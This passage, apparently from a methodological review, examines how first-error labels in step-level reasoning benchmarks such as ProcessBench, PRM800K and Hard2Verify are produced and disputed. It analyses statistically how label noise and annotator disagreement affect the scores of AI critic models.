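The likely explanation is that solutions differ in ambiguity. The first three experts settle most of the clear cases, which leaves mainly doubtful ones for the fourth and fifth. For example, suppose p is 0.98 for 18% of the solutions and 0.45 for the rest. The predicted rates are then 47.5%, 26.0% and 26.5%, very close to the published rates. Many other mixtures would fit about as well, because this one has three adjustable numbers and only two of the published rates are independent.

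The model also assumes that the later experts worked independently and to the same standard as the first three. If the later experts knew a solution was disputed, they may have read it more suspiciously, which could produce a similar pattern.

### Disputes that a vote does not detect

If experts are split between only two labels, five votes always give one of them at least three. The rule therefore never discards a two-way dispute, however evenly it divides the experts. Suppose that 60% of all qualified experts would choose step 3 and 40% would choose step 4. The chance that step 4 gets three votes first is

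10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.317

so the minority reading wins about 32% of the time. In 6% of cases, the first three experts all choose step 4, and the label looks as secure as any in the dataset.

What happens to a disputed solution depends heavily on how the dissenters divide. In each row below, 60% of experts favour the same label.

| How the other 40% divide | Leading label wins | Another label wins | Solution discarded |
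|---|---|---|---|
| All choose one other label | 68% | 32% | 0% |
| Split equally between two other labels | 68% | 12% | 20% |
| Never choose the same label as each other | 68% | 0% | 32% |

The leading label does equally well in all three cases. When it fails to win, the rule discards the solution if the dissenters are scattered across different labels, but keeps it and records the minority label if they agree with each other. Even with a 30% discard rate, the remaining labels may therefore still be open to dispute.

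Disputes between two candidate steps may well be common. Yeadon and colleagues often found that two adjacent steps were both defensible as the first error. When annotators disagree about whether a missing justification counts as an error, they will often be choosing between the gap and the first false statement.

Adding more experts helps only slowly. With the same 60/40 split, the majority of eleven experts would still favour the minority reading about 25% of the time. If the written rule allows both labels, the majority's choice is no more correct than the other.

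### Successive review

Pandit and colleagues used review instead of voting for Hard2Verify. In a pilot of several rounds, they labelled three model-written solutions themselves, went through samples with the annotators, and revised the instructions based on feedback. The main annotation then came in batches, and the researchers spot-checked each one as it arrived.

Turing, a company that supplies annotated data, provided the 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. One person labelled every step of a solution, and three rounds of review followed to resolve disagreements. Annotators could use the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models. The process took over 500 hours.

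Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took 63. If the 63 minutes cover all three rounds of review, the 200 solutions took 510 hours in total, which matches the published figure of "over 500". Each round would then have averaged 21 minutes, less than a quarter of the time spent on the first labels. If each round took 63 minutes, the total would be about 930 hours, which "over 500" would greatly understate.

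Twenty-one minutes is enough to check someone's reasoning but probably not to work through an olympiad proof from scratch. The paper's introduction calls the rounds "independent agreement checks", but the paper later describes them as checks of existing annotations for correctness and compliance with the guidelines. A reviewer who starts from an existing label may accept it if it is defensible, even if they would have chosen a different step. The original annotator's reading would then remain after all three rounds. Pandit and colleagues don't report how many labels the reviews changed, which would have given some idea of how often this happened.

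Review is good at catching oversights, because a reviewer can confirm an arithmetic slip much faster than find one. It also keeps every solution that reaches the annotators, however hard it is to label.

Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *MathDebugger*, combined independent labelling with review. Their benchmark of 6,000 machine-written mathematics questions and answers records the type of error and not the step number, but the annotators had to find the earliest error because it determined the type. If an answer sets up an equation that contradicts the problem and later works out 5 + 5 + 2 as 10, the label is "logic", for the faulty set-up. An annotator who overlooked the set-up would record "computational".

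Liang and colleagues had two annotators label each item independently, two reviewers check each label, and subject experts settle the remaining disputes. They also excluded items with several independent errors that the annotators could not reliably put in order. This rule directly addresses ambiguity about the first error's location, whereas a vote can reveal it only if the experts happen to choose different steps. But two annotators who find different logic errors will still record the same error type, so the procedure can miss disputes about which error came first.

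### Decisions by a single adjudicator

The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues had one set of labels from physicists and another from a debate between two language models. The lead author combined them and settled the disagreements without seeing whether the physicists or the models had proposed each label. An adjudicator who knew the source might have favored one of them by default.

This process left 42 of the 237 solutions (18%) with a label set by the author. These included 16 of the 24 solutions (two thirds) with a correct answer and a reasoning error, and 26 of the other 213 (12%). The labels therefore depend most on one person's judgement in the group where the final answer is correct and gives no sign of the error.

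The count of 42 may also understate the author's influence. Physicists had labelled 174 of the solutions, and the published agreement rates imply that the two sides gave different first-error labels to about 54 of these. In roughly 36 cases only one side found an error, and in about 18 they named different steps. The 42 evidently don't include every dispute and may leave out cases where the author adopted one of the two proposals. Another 63 solutions had no label from the physicists, so their final labels come from the models' debate and the author's review.

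An adjudicator who can't see where a label came from can still favour one reading of the rules. The author who settled the disputes had also taught the annotators the scheme, by labelling the worked examples and recording the training video. This author also consulted Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 during adjudication and accidentally used Claude Fable 5 on about three disputed solutions. Fable 5 was later one of the critics in the study, but excluding it does not change the main results.

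In Chu and colleagues' study of factual answers, two annotators labelled each answer. If they disagreed, or if any set of labels failed a consistency check, a seventh person adjudicated the whole answer using the same guidelines. This happened for 823 of the 2,598 answers (31.7%), and none of the 823 had to be discarded.

In an earlier screening, two people checked 1,300 questions to see whether the supplied evidence supported exactly one answer, and a third settled 184 disagreements. They excluded 434 questions, mostly because the evidence lacked a necessary link or the question was ambiguous. They didn't use the models' answers, so they couldn't favour answers whose errors were easy to locate, but the exclusions did change the mix of questions. Of the three source datasets, MuSiQue lost 345 of its 600 questions and 2WikiMultiHopQA lost only 22 of its 300.

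The earlier example, where 60% of experts favour step 3 and 40% favour step 4, illustrates the effect of a single adjudicator. The table gives the chance that the dataset records step 4 under different procedures.

| Procedure | Chance of recording the minority reading |
|---|---|
| One annotator, whose label stands | 40% |
| Two annotators, with a random third expert settling disagreements | 35% |
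| Three of five experts | 32% |
| Two annotators, with an adjudicator who always prefers step 3 | 16% |
| Two annotators, with an adjudicator who always prefers step 4 | 64% |

The first row also applies to review by people who always defer to the existing label. A fixed adjudicator can do much better or much worse than a vote, depending on which reading they prefer. They will apply that preference to every similar dispute, which makes the labels more consistent. If the preference is clear, such as treating any missing justification as an error, the researchers can also write it down as a rule and give it to the critics, which they can't do with the random element in a vote.

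However, adjudication only reaches cases where the first two annotators disagree. If experts are split 60/40 between two steps, two experts chosen at random agree 52% of the time, and in almost a third of those cases they agree on the minority reading.

### Screening the annotators

Lightman and colleagues controlled quality in PRM800K mainly by screening labellers. Before the second phase, each candidate labelled 30 test questions for which the researchers had marked the steps that it was "reasonable to label as incorrect", and had to agree with these markings at least 75% of the time.

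The researchers kept checking the labellers during the second phase by mixing 10 to 20 more test questions in with the ordinary ones in each of its ten rounds. They stopped using labellers whose results had declined too much, and turned common mistakes into training material.

The raw dataset contains 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, and having three experts vote on each would have been extremely expensive. Filtering reduced the set by about a quarter, to about 75,000 solutions. ProcessBench lost a similar share, but for different reasons. Here, the researchers removed quality-control labels and labels from tasks that a labeller had been unable to complete.

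The test's wording is also sensible, because it seems to let an annotator pass by choosing any defensible step when there is more than one. The test would therefore mostly catch carelessness, but it wouldn't make two annotators with different standards choose the same step.

For *MathDebugger*, Liang and colleagues set a stricter limit and discarded all the work of any annotator whose accuracy fell below 90%. They measured accuracy against the labels that remained after consensus and adjudication. This removes careless annotators, but it can also remove careful ones who read the rules differently. If 15% of the items allow two readings and an annotator always chooses the one that is rejected, their accuracy will be at most 85% even if they never make a mistake. If the researchers calculate agreement after these exclusions, it will also look higher than it was among the original annotators.

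### Reference solutions and final answers

The outcome of a dispute also depends on what the annotators could see. The ProcessBench experts had complete reference solutions, because their hesitation over hard problems had slowed the work and made the labels less reliable. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labellers towards one way to solve the problem, but they provided final answers, which can help labellers notice and correct their own misunderstandings.

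A reference solution can lead a labeller to reject valid steps that differ from it, but judging without one can also be difficult. In the cosine example, a correct solution reduces cos 568° to cos 208° and then to cos 152°. A model could also subtract 568 from 720 and get cos 152° in one step. A labeller who expects to see 208° may pause over this and, if tired, mark the valid step as wrong. That risk is small when the alternative takes a few seconds to check. For an olympiad proof with an unfamiliar strategy, comparison with a reference is much harder, but so is judging the proof without one.

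The policies may differ partly because the problems differ in difficulty. All the PRM800K problems come from MATH, whereas well over half of the ProcessBench solutions are to harder, olympiad-level problems. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues chose a policy between the two, giving annotators the official solutions with a warning that each was only one possible approach.

A final answer alone can also influence annotators. In the second phase of PRM800K, only 13.2% of the solutions were correct, so a labeller who compared the final answer with the reference would usually know that the solution contained a mistake. When the answers match, a labeller has less reason to keep looking. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that access to the reference answers may have made subtle errors easier to miss in their solutions with correct final answers.

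None of these projects had people label the same solutions with and without a reference, so the size of the effect on human annotators is unknown. The closest evidence comes from the critics in the physics study. When they received the correct final answer, they flagged a step after the labelled first error in 34.7% of faulty solutions, up from 20.9%, while the share of missed errors fell from 38.3% to 16.5%. This may be because the critics were working backwards from the wrong conclusion, but the study doesn't establish that.

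A wrong reference answer did more damage. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the critics sound solutions and told them that a different, incorrect answer was known to be right. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and in 82.9% of the new flags the critic blamed a step in the middle of the argument rather than the conclusion. Physicists may be harder to mislead than these models, but an annotator who trusts a faulty reference could also mark a first error in a solution that has none.

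Chu and colleagues avoid much of this problem by revealing information in stages. Annotators judged each step without seeing the model's submitted answer or the reference answer. They saw the submitted answer only when they had to decide whether the reasoning supported it, and the reference answer only at the end. This was practical because the question came with the evidence needed to check each step. Experts checking an olympiad proof have no such evidence, and without a reference solution they would face the uncertainty that led Zheng and colleagues to provide one.

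## The mathematics of scoring a critic against noisy labels

A critic earns a point when its answer matches the recorded label. If the label is wrong, a critic that finds the true first error loses the point, so even a critic that never makes a mistake will usually score below 100%, by an amount that depends on how many labels are wrong. Imperfect critics can lose fewer points to wrong labels if they tend to make the same mistakes as the annotators.

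### The basic result

Suppose each solution has exactly one right label, the one you get by applying the annotation rule correctly. Let q be the probability that the recorded label is right, a the probability that the critic is right, and c the probability that the two match given that both are wrong.

The critic matches the label if both are right, or if both are wrong in the same way. If their errors are independent, its measured accuracy m is

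m = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)c

With q = 0.90, a = 0.95 and c = 0.2, the score is 0.855 + 0.001 = 0.856. A critic that is wrong 5% of the time therefore appears to be wrong 14.4% of the time. The value of c hardly matters here, since even c = 1 would raise the score only to 0.860.

A perfect critic has a = 1 and scores q, which is the measured ceiling. The measured gap between any two critics is the true gap multiplied by q − (1 − q)c, which is 0.88 in this example, so the five points between this critic and a perfect one become 4.4.

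The factor is positive whenever more than half the labels are correct. Independent noise therefore brings critics' scores closer together but doesn't change their ranking, except through chance variation in the sample.

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves a similar ceiling for classifiers. The proof assumes that the recorded label depends only on the true label, and that, for each true label, the right label is recorded at least as often as any wrong one. For first-error labels, the first assumption would mean that annotators are equally likely to record step 4 in every solution whose first error is at step 3. That is unrealistic because some errors are much easier to locate than others.

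Noise also makes a real difference between critics harder to detect. Suppose two critics have true accuracies of 95% and 90% and make independent errors. The noisy labels in this example increase the number of solutions needed to detect the difference by about 20% if both critics check the same solutions, and by a factor of about 2.6 if they check different ones. Using the same solutions helps because both critics usually lose a point when a label is wrong.

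The formula can also be solved for a, which gives a corrected estimate of the critic's true accuracy:

a = (m − (1 − q)c) / (q − (1 − q)c)

This correction depends heavily on the independence assumption. Without it, a score of 0.856 with q = 0.90 is compatible with any true accuracy from 75.6% (if the critic repeats every wrong label) to 95.6% (if it gets all the mislabelled solutions right).

Some dependence is almost inevitable, because solutions that are hard for annotators are usually hard for critics too. Suppose that in the easier half of a benchmark the labels and the critic are each right 98% of the time, while in the harder half the labels are right 82% of the time and the critic 60%. The averages are q = 0.90 and a = 0.79, for which the formula gives a score of 0.715, but the actual score would be about 0.733. Shared difficulty alone can't raise the critic's score above the ceiling,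 because within each half the critic still scores less than the share of labels that are right.

### The ceiling on F1

F1 in ProcessBench combines a critic's accuracy on error labels with its accuracy on "no error" labels. Suppose that 85% of the error labels and 97% of the "no error" labels are right. A perfect critic would get exactly those two accuracies, so its F1 would be

2 × 0.85 × 0.97 / (0.85 + 0.97) ≈ 0.906

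Both percentages are invented. An error label can be wrong because it names the wrong step or because the solution contains no error, whereas a "no error" label is wrong only if every expert behind it missed an error. The table keeps the percentage for "no error" labels at 97% and varies the percentage for error labels.

| Error labels that are right | Highest F1 for a perfect critic |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.960 |
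| 85% | 0.906 |
| 75% | 0.846 |
| 65% | 0.778 |

The ceiling can differ between sets of problems in the same benchmark. The experts who labelled ProcessBench agreed less often on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones, so the olympiad labels may well be noisier. If they are, label noise accounts for part of any drop in a critic's F1 from the grade-school set to the olympiad set.

### Critics that share the annotators' errors

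The ceiling doesn't hold for a critic that makes the same mistakes as the annotators. Let r be the critic's accuracy on solutions with a right label, and d the share of wrong labels that it repeats. Then, with no assumption of independence,

m = qr + (1 − q)d

The table compares three invented critics on a benchmark where 90% of the labels are right.

| Critic | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
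|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong 5% of the time, independently of the annotators | 95% | 85.6% |
| Right on 98% of correctly labelled solutions; repeats 70% of the wrong labels and gets the other mislabelled solutions right | 91.2% | 95.2% |

The last critic is the least accurate of the three but has the highest score. It beats the perfect critic because critics earn a point for repeating a wrong label but not for correcting it. A critic that scores m > q must have repeated at least (m − q)/(1 − q) of the wrong labels, which is 52% here. On a small benchmark, a score slightly above q could also be luck.

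Annotators may have unwritten habits, such as always excusing a particular kind of gap. A critic can learn these habits if its training labels came from the same annotators as the test labels, or from people with the same training. It will learn them as readily as a written convention, such as LeanPRM's rule for unfinished proofs. Applying the written rule is correct, but a high score may also partly reflect the unwritten habits.

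In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used datasets. They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, then had five crowd workers check each flagged label, or a sample of the flagged labels in the two largest datasets. Most of the errors were systematic, such as labeling a picture of a tiger as a cheetah, rather than random.

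One of the datasets was the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 models on the 1,428 mislabelled images for which the workers agreed on a replacement label. NASNet-large ranked first against the original labels but 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first.

The ranking on the full test set hardly changed, because these images made up only 2.9% of those with a settled label. But Northcutt and colleagues estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if that share rose to about 9%.

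They don't establish why the larger models did worse on the corrected labels. The models may have learned the errors from similar mistakes in their training data, or developers may have favoured designs that scored well on the flawed test set. The comparison may also favour ResNet models, since the algorithm used ResNet-50's predictions to flag the images and suggest replacement labels. Still, the result shows that the model that scores best on the recorded labels can be among the worst on the images where those labels are wrong.

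Measured accuracy can therefore be too high as well as too low. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on true accuracy. The formula for m also gives this bound when errors are independent and the critic is right at least half the time. The third critic in the table violates the bound, with a measured accuracy of 95.2% and a true accuracy of 91.2%.

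### Why agreement is not the ceiling

A critic scored against one annotator's labels can exceed the agreement rate between two annotators, because both annotators' errors reduce their agreement, while only the errors of the annotator who supplied the labels affect the critic's score. Researchers often mistakenly treat the agreement rate as the highest score that a model could reach.

Suppose each annotator is right with probability h and their errors are independent. They agree with probability

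h² + (1 − h)²c

where c is now the chance that two wrong annotators give the same answer. If that rarely happens, they agree about h² of the time. The 51.4% agreement between physicists and models in the physics study is then compatible with h ≈ 0.72. A perfect critic scored against either set of labels would get about 72%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% would get about 65%. In general, a critic will agree with the annotators more often than they agree with each other whenever a is greater than h.

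The estimate h = 0.72 assumes that the physicists and the models are equally accurate, but accuracies of 60% and 86% would produce the same agreement. It also assumes that wrong answers never coincide. If two wrong answers coincide with probability c = 0.2, h falls to about 0.70, and with c = 0.5 it falls to about 0.68. If both sides misread the rules in the same way, h could be even lower.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested the claim with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators sorted items into two classes, with some randomness in each decision. Each labelled half of a 1,000-item training set, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model trained on the combined labels then classified the test items.

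Over 100 runs, the annotators' labels matched each other with an average F1 (the standard information retrieval measure, not the ProcessBench version) of 0.58, while the model's labels matched theirs with an average of 0.67. The corresponding kappas were 0.16 and 0.35. The model did better because it always chose the more probable class, whereas each annotator sometimes chose the other.

Richie and colleagues then gave the annotators different thresholds and varied their randomness. They also made some models random and hid from some models a variable that the annotators used. In 46 of the 54 combinations, the model still agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. Its lead grew when the annotators' thresholds were further apart, because it learned a compromise between them.

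These simulations don't show that the model was more accurate than people, since there was no right answer apart from the annotators' tendencies. Similarly, when a critic beats human agreement, the score alone doesn't show whether it is better at finding errors or has likewise learned a compromise between the annotators' standards.

When several experts vote, the ceiling depends on the accuracy of the final label, which can be far higher than that of any single expert. Suppose each expert is right 72% of the time, the solution has eight steps, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the eight other possible labels. The ProcessBench rule, which requires three matching votes out of at most five, would then discard about 13% of the solutions, and about 99.6% of the remaining labels would be right. So if the experts' mistakes were all independent, the measured ceiling would be close to 100%,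 even though two experts would agree only about half the time.

This suggests that most of the noise left after a vote comes from mistakes that experts share or from solutions with more than one defensible label. The formula for independent errors describes neither case well.

### Estimating annotators' error rates

Researchers can estimate annotators' accuracy even when nobody knows the right labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presented a method for medical records in which every observer may be wrong. The documentation for Stan, a statistical modelling language, describes the model as having an unknown true category for each item, an overall frequency for each category, and each annotator's probability of giving each answer for each true category.

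The method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates each annotator's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to calculate the probability of each label for each item, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Annotators who are usually right get more weight.

Yes-or-no judgements from two annotators are not enough to estimate each annotator's error rates, as Walter and Irwig (1988) explain in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. The model has five unknowns: a false-alarm rate and a miss rate for each annotator, and how common the condition is. The two annotators' answers provide only three independent frequencies. With three annotators, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies, so the estimates become possible without further assumptions about the rates.

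In one of their examples, three radiologists looked for thickening of the lining of the lungs in X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. Under the model, they missed an estimated 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% of the true cases. Estimates based on the majority vote were lower, at 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8%. Treating the majority vote as the truth therefore makes the voters look more accurate than they do under the model.

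The model assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is known, but Walter and Irwig warn that shared errors violate this assumption. Annotators who make the same mistakes agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, so the model underestimates their error rates. An annotator who appears less skilled may just not share those mistakes.

First-error labels are a poor fit for the basic version of the model. An eight-step solution has nine possible labels, which means 224 unknowns with three annotators. Dawid and Skene had only 63 in their study of five anaesthetists, who rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. Walter and Irwig expect even those estimates to be very unstable except in very large samples. Step 3 in one solution also has nothing in common with step 3 in another, so an annotator's tendency to miss errors at step 3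 isn't a stable trait.

A simpler version could give each annotator a single accuracy and treat every wrong label as equally likely, but annotators who miss the right step tend to choose a nearby one.

Researchers can instead have experts carefully relabel a random sample. If the experts confirm 180 of 200 labels, q is about 90%, with a margin of error of roughly four percentage points. The sample should be random because relabeling only the cases where a critic's answer differs from the label would miss wrong labels that match the critic's answer.

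Northcutt and colleagues first estimated that 6% of ImageNet's labels were wrong, based on images that an algorithm had flagged. When experts also checked a random sample of unflagged images, they found problems with 16% of them, which raised the estimate for the whole set to about 20%. But in more than half of the unflagged images with problems, both the recorded label and the alternative applied.

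### Solutions with several defensible labels

A solution can have two defensible first errors, just as a photograph of two objects can have two correct labels. Asking for the probability that the recorded label is right then makes little sense, so q has no clear meaning. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, argues more generally that treating differences between annotators as noise assumes a single truth.

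The same agreement rate can come from mistakes or from ambiguity. Two hypothetical versions of the physics study would both give about 51% agreement. In the first, every solution has one right label, each side finds it 72% of the time, and their wrong answers never coincide. A perfect critic would then score 72% against either side, because the other 28% of that side's labels are mistakes. In the second, every solution has two defensible labels, which experts choose in the proportion 58 to 42. None of the labels are mistakes, but a critic can score at most 58% against one expert's labels, by always choosing the more popular step.

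The second case has no single ceiling. Suppose that 30% of a benchmark's solutions have two defensible labels and the other labels are all right. A critic that always gives a defensible answer could score anywhere from 70% to 100%, depending on how often it chooses the recorded one. If it chose at random, it would average 85%. A critic that had learned which step the annotators prefer would score higher than that, even if it were no better at finding errors.

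Northcutt and colleagues treated the two problems separately. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that failed the crowd workers' check, 1,428 had a clear replacement. For the other 1,488, the workers thought both labels applied, thought neither did, or couldn't reach a majority. The researchers left these images out of the corrected scores because they couldn't determine the right answer. Discarding disputed solutions in ProcessBench has a similar effect.

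*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) reviews work that keeps annotators' disagreements instead of combining their labels into one. It cites findings that this can make models more accurate, better calibrated and more responsive to minority views. The approach suits disputes over how much justification a proof needs better than it suits plain mistakes, since the formula in the cosine example would be false even if most annotators accepted it.

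### Other ways to score

A benchmark could give credit for neighbouring steps, for any step on a list of acceptable answers, or in proportion to how many annotators chose the critic's answer. In the invented example below, five experts gave the labels 3, 3, 3, 4 and −1 to an eight-step solution, and an adjudicator decided that steps 3 and 4 were both acceptable.

| Critic's answer | Exact label (3) | Within one step | Share of experts | Accepted steps (3 or 4) |
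|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Allowing a difference of one step is the cheapest option because it needs no new labels. But it gives full credit for step 2, which no expert chose, and none for defensible labels further apart, such as 1 and 3 in the prime-number example. Because it also makes guessing easier, Yeadon and colleagues rescale the scores:

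skill = (L − L_chance) / (1 − L_chance)

where L is the share of errors the critic locates and L_chance is the share it would locate by flagging the same solutions but choosing steps at random. For eight-step solutions, where the chance rates are 12.5% for the exact step and 34.4% within one step, a critic that flags every faulty solution and finds the exact step in 50% of them has a skill of 0.43. It would have to land within one step 62.5% of the time just to get the same skill under the looser rule.

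Even this correction slightly overstates a critic's skill. Yeadon and colleagues point out that critics tend to flag early steps, so a random baseline with the same tendency would be harder to beat. In ProcessBench, where many errors come early, a critic could beat uniform guessing just by always choosing an early step.

Scoring a critic by the share of experts who agree with it preserves the disagreement, but it requires several labels for every solution. A critic also does best by predicting the step most experts will choose, and it earns as much credit for matching a careless label as for matching a considered minority view.

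The highest possible score then varies from solution to solution, and small panels make it look too high. If experts as a whole split 60/40 between two steps, a critic can match a random expert at most 60% of the time. But in a panel of five, whichever step leads gets 70% of the votes on average, because chance often exaggerates one side's lead. The ProcessBench procedure would make this worse, because it stops asking experts as soon as three agree.

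A list of accepted steps handles defensible alternatives most directly, and a critic that always gives a defensible answer can score 100%. The screening test for PRM800K labellers worked in a similar way. The main drawback is the expert time required, since someone has to consider every plausible reading of each solution rather than choose one. Judges also need a rule for how lenient to be. Accepting two steps out of eight doubles the chance of a lucky guess from 12.5% to 25%, so these scores also need to be corrected for chance.

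Lists of accepted answers are hard to combine with F1 when experts disagree about whether a solution contains an error at all. If both −1 (no error) and step 3 are acceptable, the solution belongs with neither the faulty solutions nor the correct ones, so the benchmark would have to leave it out or report it separately.

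## Evidence from critics scored on disputed labels

A critic's answers may differ from the recorded labels because the labels are noisy, the critic misses errors, or its prompt describes a slightly different task. A score alone doesn't separate these causes, but researchers can change the critic or its prompt while keeping the labels fixed, or compare the critic's scores on solutions with more and less reliable labels.

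### Current scores on ProcessBench

In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues published tests of four commercial models and several small open ones on five benchmarks. The small models in the table all started as Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. The researchers trained one copy on the human labels in PRM800K and another on the labels in LeanPRM, using the same method and number of updates.

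| Critic | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | PRMBench | LeanPRM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 48.6 | 71.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 | 48.6 | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 47.6 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 | 47.1 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 43.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on LeanPRM | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 47.4 | 74.7 |
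| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 74.3 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 42.5 | 48.2 |

The columns measure different things. The ProcessBench figure is the mean F1 over its four sets of problems. On Hard2Verify, a critic only had to decide whether a solution contained any error. On IMO-GradingBench, it had to decide whether human graders had given an olympiad proof full marks. The PRMBench figure is the share of solutions in which the critic correctly identified the first error. The LeanPRM-Bench figure is the share of proofs in which it labeled every step correctly, which amounts to finding the first error because every later step also counts as incorrect.

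The three Claude models are within 0.4 points of each other on ProcessBench, but about five points apart on Hard2Verify and on IMO-GradingBench. A ceiling on ProcessBench scores caused by disputed labels would produce this bunching. But a perfect critic would score as low as 85 only if about a quarter of the error labels were wrong, assuming that 97% of the "no error" labels are right. That is a lot for labels that three experts each chose, although it could happen if the experts shared habits or if many solutions have two defensible first errors. The scores may also be close because the three models are closely related and make the same mistakes. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not relabel the solutions, so their scores don't show where the ceiling is.

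The small model trained on PRM800K comes within two points of Claude Sonnet 5 on ProcessBench but trails it by 20 points on Hard2Verify and 24 on IMO-GradingBench. Independent label noise shrinks the gaps between critics, but it can't explain this difference, because shrinking a 20-point gap to two would take so many wrong labels that no critic could score 85. More likely, the ProcessBench solutions are easier to check, or the small model has learned how human annotators label this kind of solution.

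GPT-5.6 Sol scores about five points below the Claude models on ProcessBench but higher than two of them on Hard2Verify. It ran through OpenAI's Codex tool, which added its own instructions to the prompt, so the models weren't compared under quite the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol may also apply a different standard of justification. The shared prompt called for a verdict on each step without specifying how much justification a step needs, so none of the critics received ProcessBench's rule on missing justifications.

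Scores on PRMBench are closer together. The four commercial models score between 47.1 and 48.6, and the small model trained on LeanPRM scores 47.4. Pandit and colleagues explain that PRMBench was made by having a language model insert errors into correct solutions from PRM800K. If some of the inserted changes don't count as errors under the critics' prompt, or if some of the original solutions already contained a mistake, a better critic would still lose those points. But a weakness that all the critics share would produce the same pattern of scores.

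### Changing the critic and keeping the labels

If a new prompt raises a critic's score on the same labels, the old score was below the ceiling. Pandit and colleagues compared two prompts on Hard2Verify with 23 models. One asked for the index of the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench. The other asked for a verdict on every step, and the researchers took the first step marked incorrect as the critic's answer.

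Asking for a verdict on every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, on the same F1 measure as ProcessBench. Of the 23 models, 12 improved and 11 got worse, with ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B falling from 45.2 to 33.6. Pandit and colleagues suggest that the format makes a model inspect each step more closely, which helps only if it can judge the steps well. The benchmark has only 200 solutions, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

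The choice of prompt also changed the ranking. OpenAI's o4-mini scored about five points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro when both had to give an index, but about nine points lower when both had to label every step. A gap of a few points between two critics is therefore weak evidence of which is better at finding errors, unless the researchers have tried more than one prompt.

Longer reasoning had a similar effect. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the open model gpt-oss-20B from low to high, its F1 on individual steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort answers barely helped. Voting would have cancelled out random mistakes, so most of the model's mistakes must have been consistent across answers. Longer reasoning doesn't reveal the annotators' unwritten habits, so the improvement probably came from detecting errors that the model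 had missed.

Training methods can matter even more. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on a fifth of PRM800K to score each step directly, and it reached an F1 of 56.6 on ProcessBench. The PRM800K-trained critic in the table started from the same model and reached 83.0. It trained on a little under half of the dataset and wrote out its reasoning before giving any labels. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but they used the same benchmark labels, so label noise can't account for the 26-point gap.

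### Solutions on which the labellers agreed

Yeadon and colleagues scored eight critics on exact localisation, the share of faulty solutions for which a critic reports an error and names the labelled step. Without the reference answer, the critics averaged 0.261 on the 107 faulty physics solutions (95% confidence interval 0.212 to 0.312). The physicists and the two debating models had often disagreed about where the first error was, so noisy labels could partly explain the low average.

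Disputed labels can't explain most of the critics' failures to locate the first error. The critics named no step in 38.3% of cases, a step before the labelled one in 14.7%, and a step after it in 20.9%. Even if every misplaced flag marked a defensible first error, localisation accuracy would rise only to about 0.62.

Yeadon and colleagues also scored the critics on the 19 solutions where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all named the same step. Localisation rose to 0.382, which implies an average of about 0.235 on the other 88. The critics therefore failed to locate the first error more than 60% of the time even on the most secure labels.

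The agreed solutions were probably easier, since an error that stands out to the labellers is likely to stand out to a critic too. The selection may also favour these critics because one set of labels came from language models, so every agreed error was one that language models could locate. Yeadon and colleagues therefore describe the result as a robustness check, not an estimate of what the critics would score without label noise. Nineteen solutions is also a small sample.

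Still, the comparison gives a rough idea of how much label noise there could be. Suppose the agreed solutions were no easier than the rest and all 19 of their labels were right. Label noise could then explain the whole drop from 0.382 to 0.235 only if nearly 40% of the other 88 labels were wrong. If the agreed solutions were easier, fewer wrong labels would be needed.

Critics also did better on the same labels when they had more information.

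| What the critic received | All 107 faulty solutions | 19 agreed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 0.261 | 0.382 |
| A reference answer described as unverified | 0.291 | 0.461 |
| A reference answer described as correct | 0.379 | 0.632 |
| The correct answer, after committing to a first verdict | 0.418 | 0.690 |

A critic without the answer therefore scored well below any limit set by the labels. Some of the gain from having the answer may arise because the labellers had the reference answers too. That could lead critics and labellers to pick the same step without making either more accurate.

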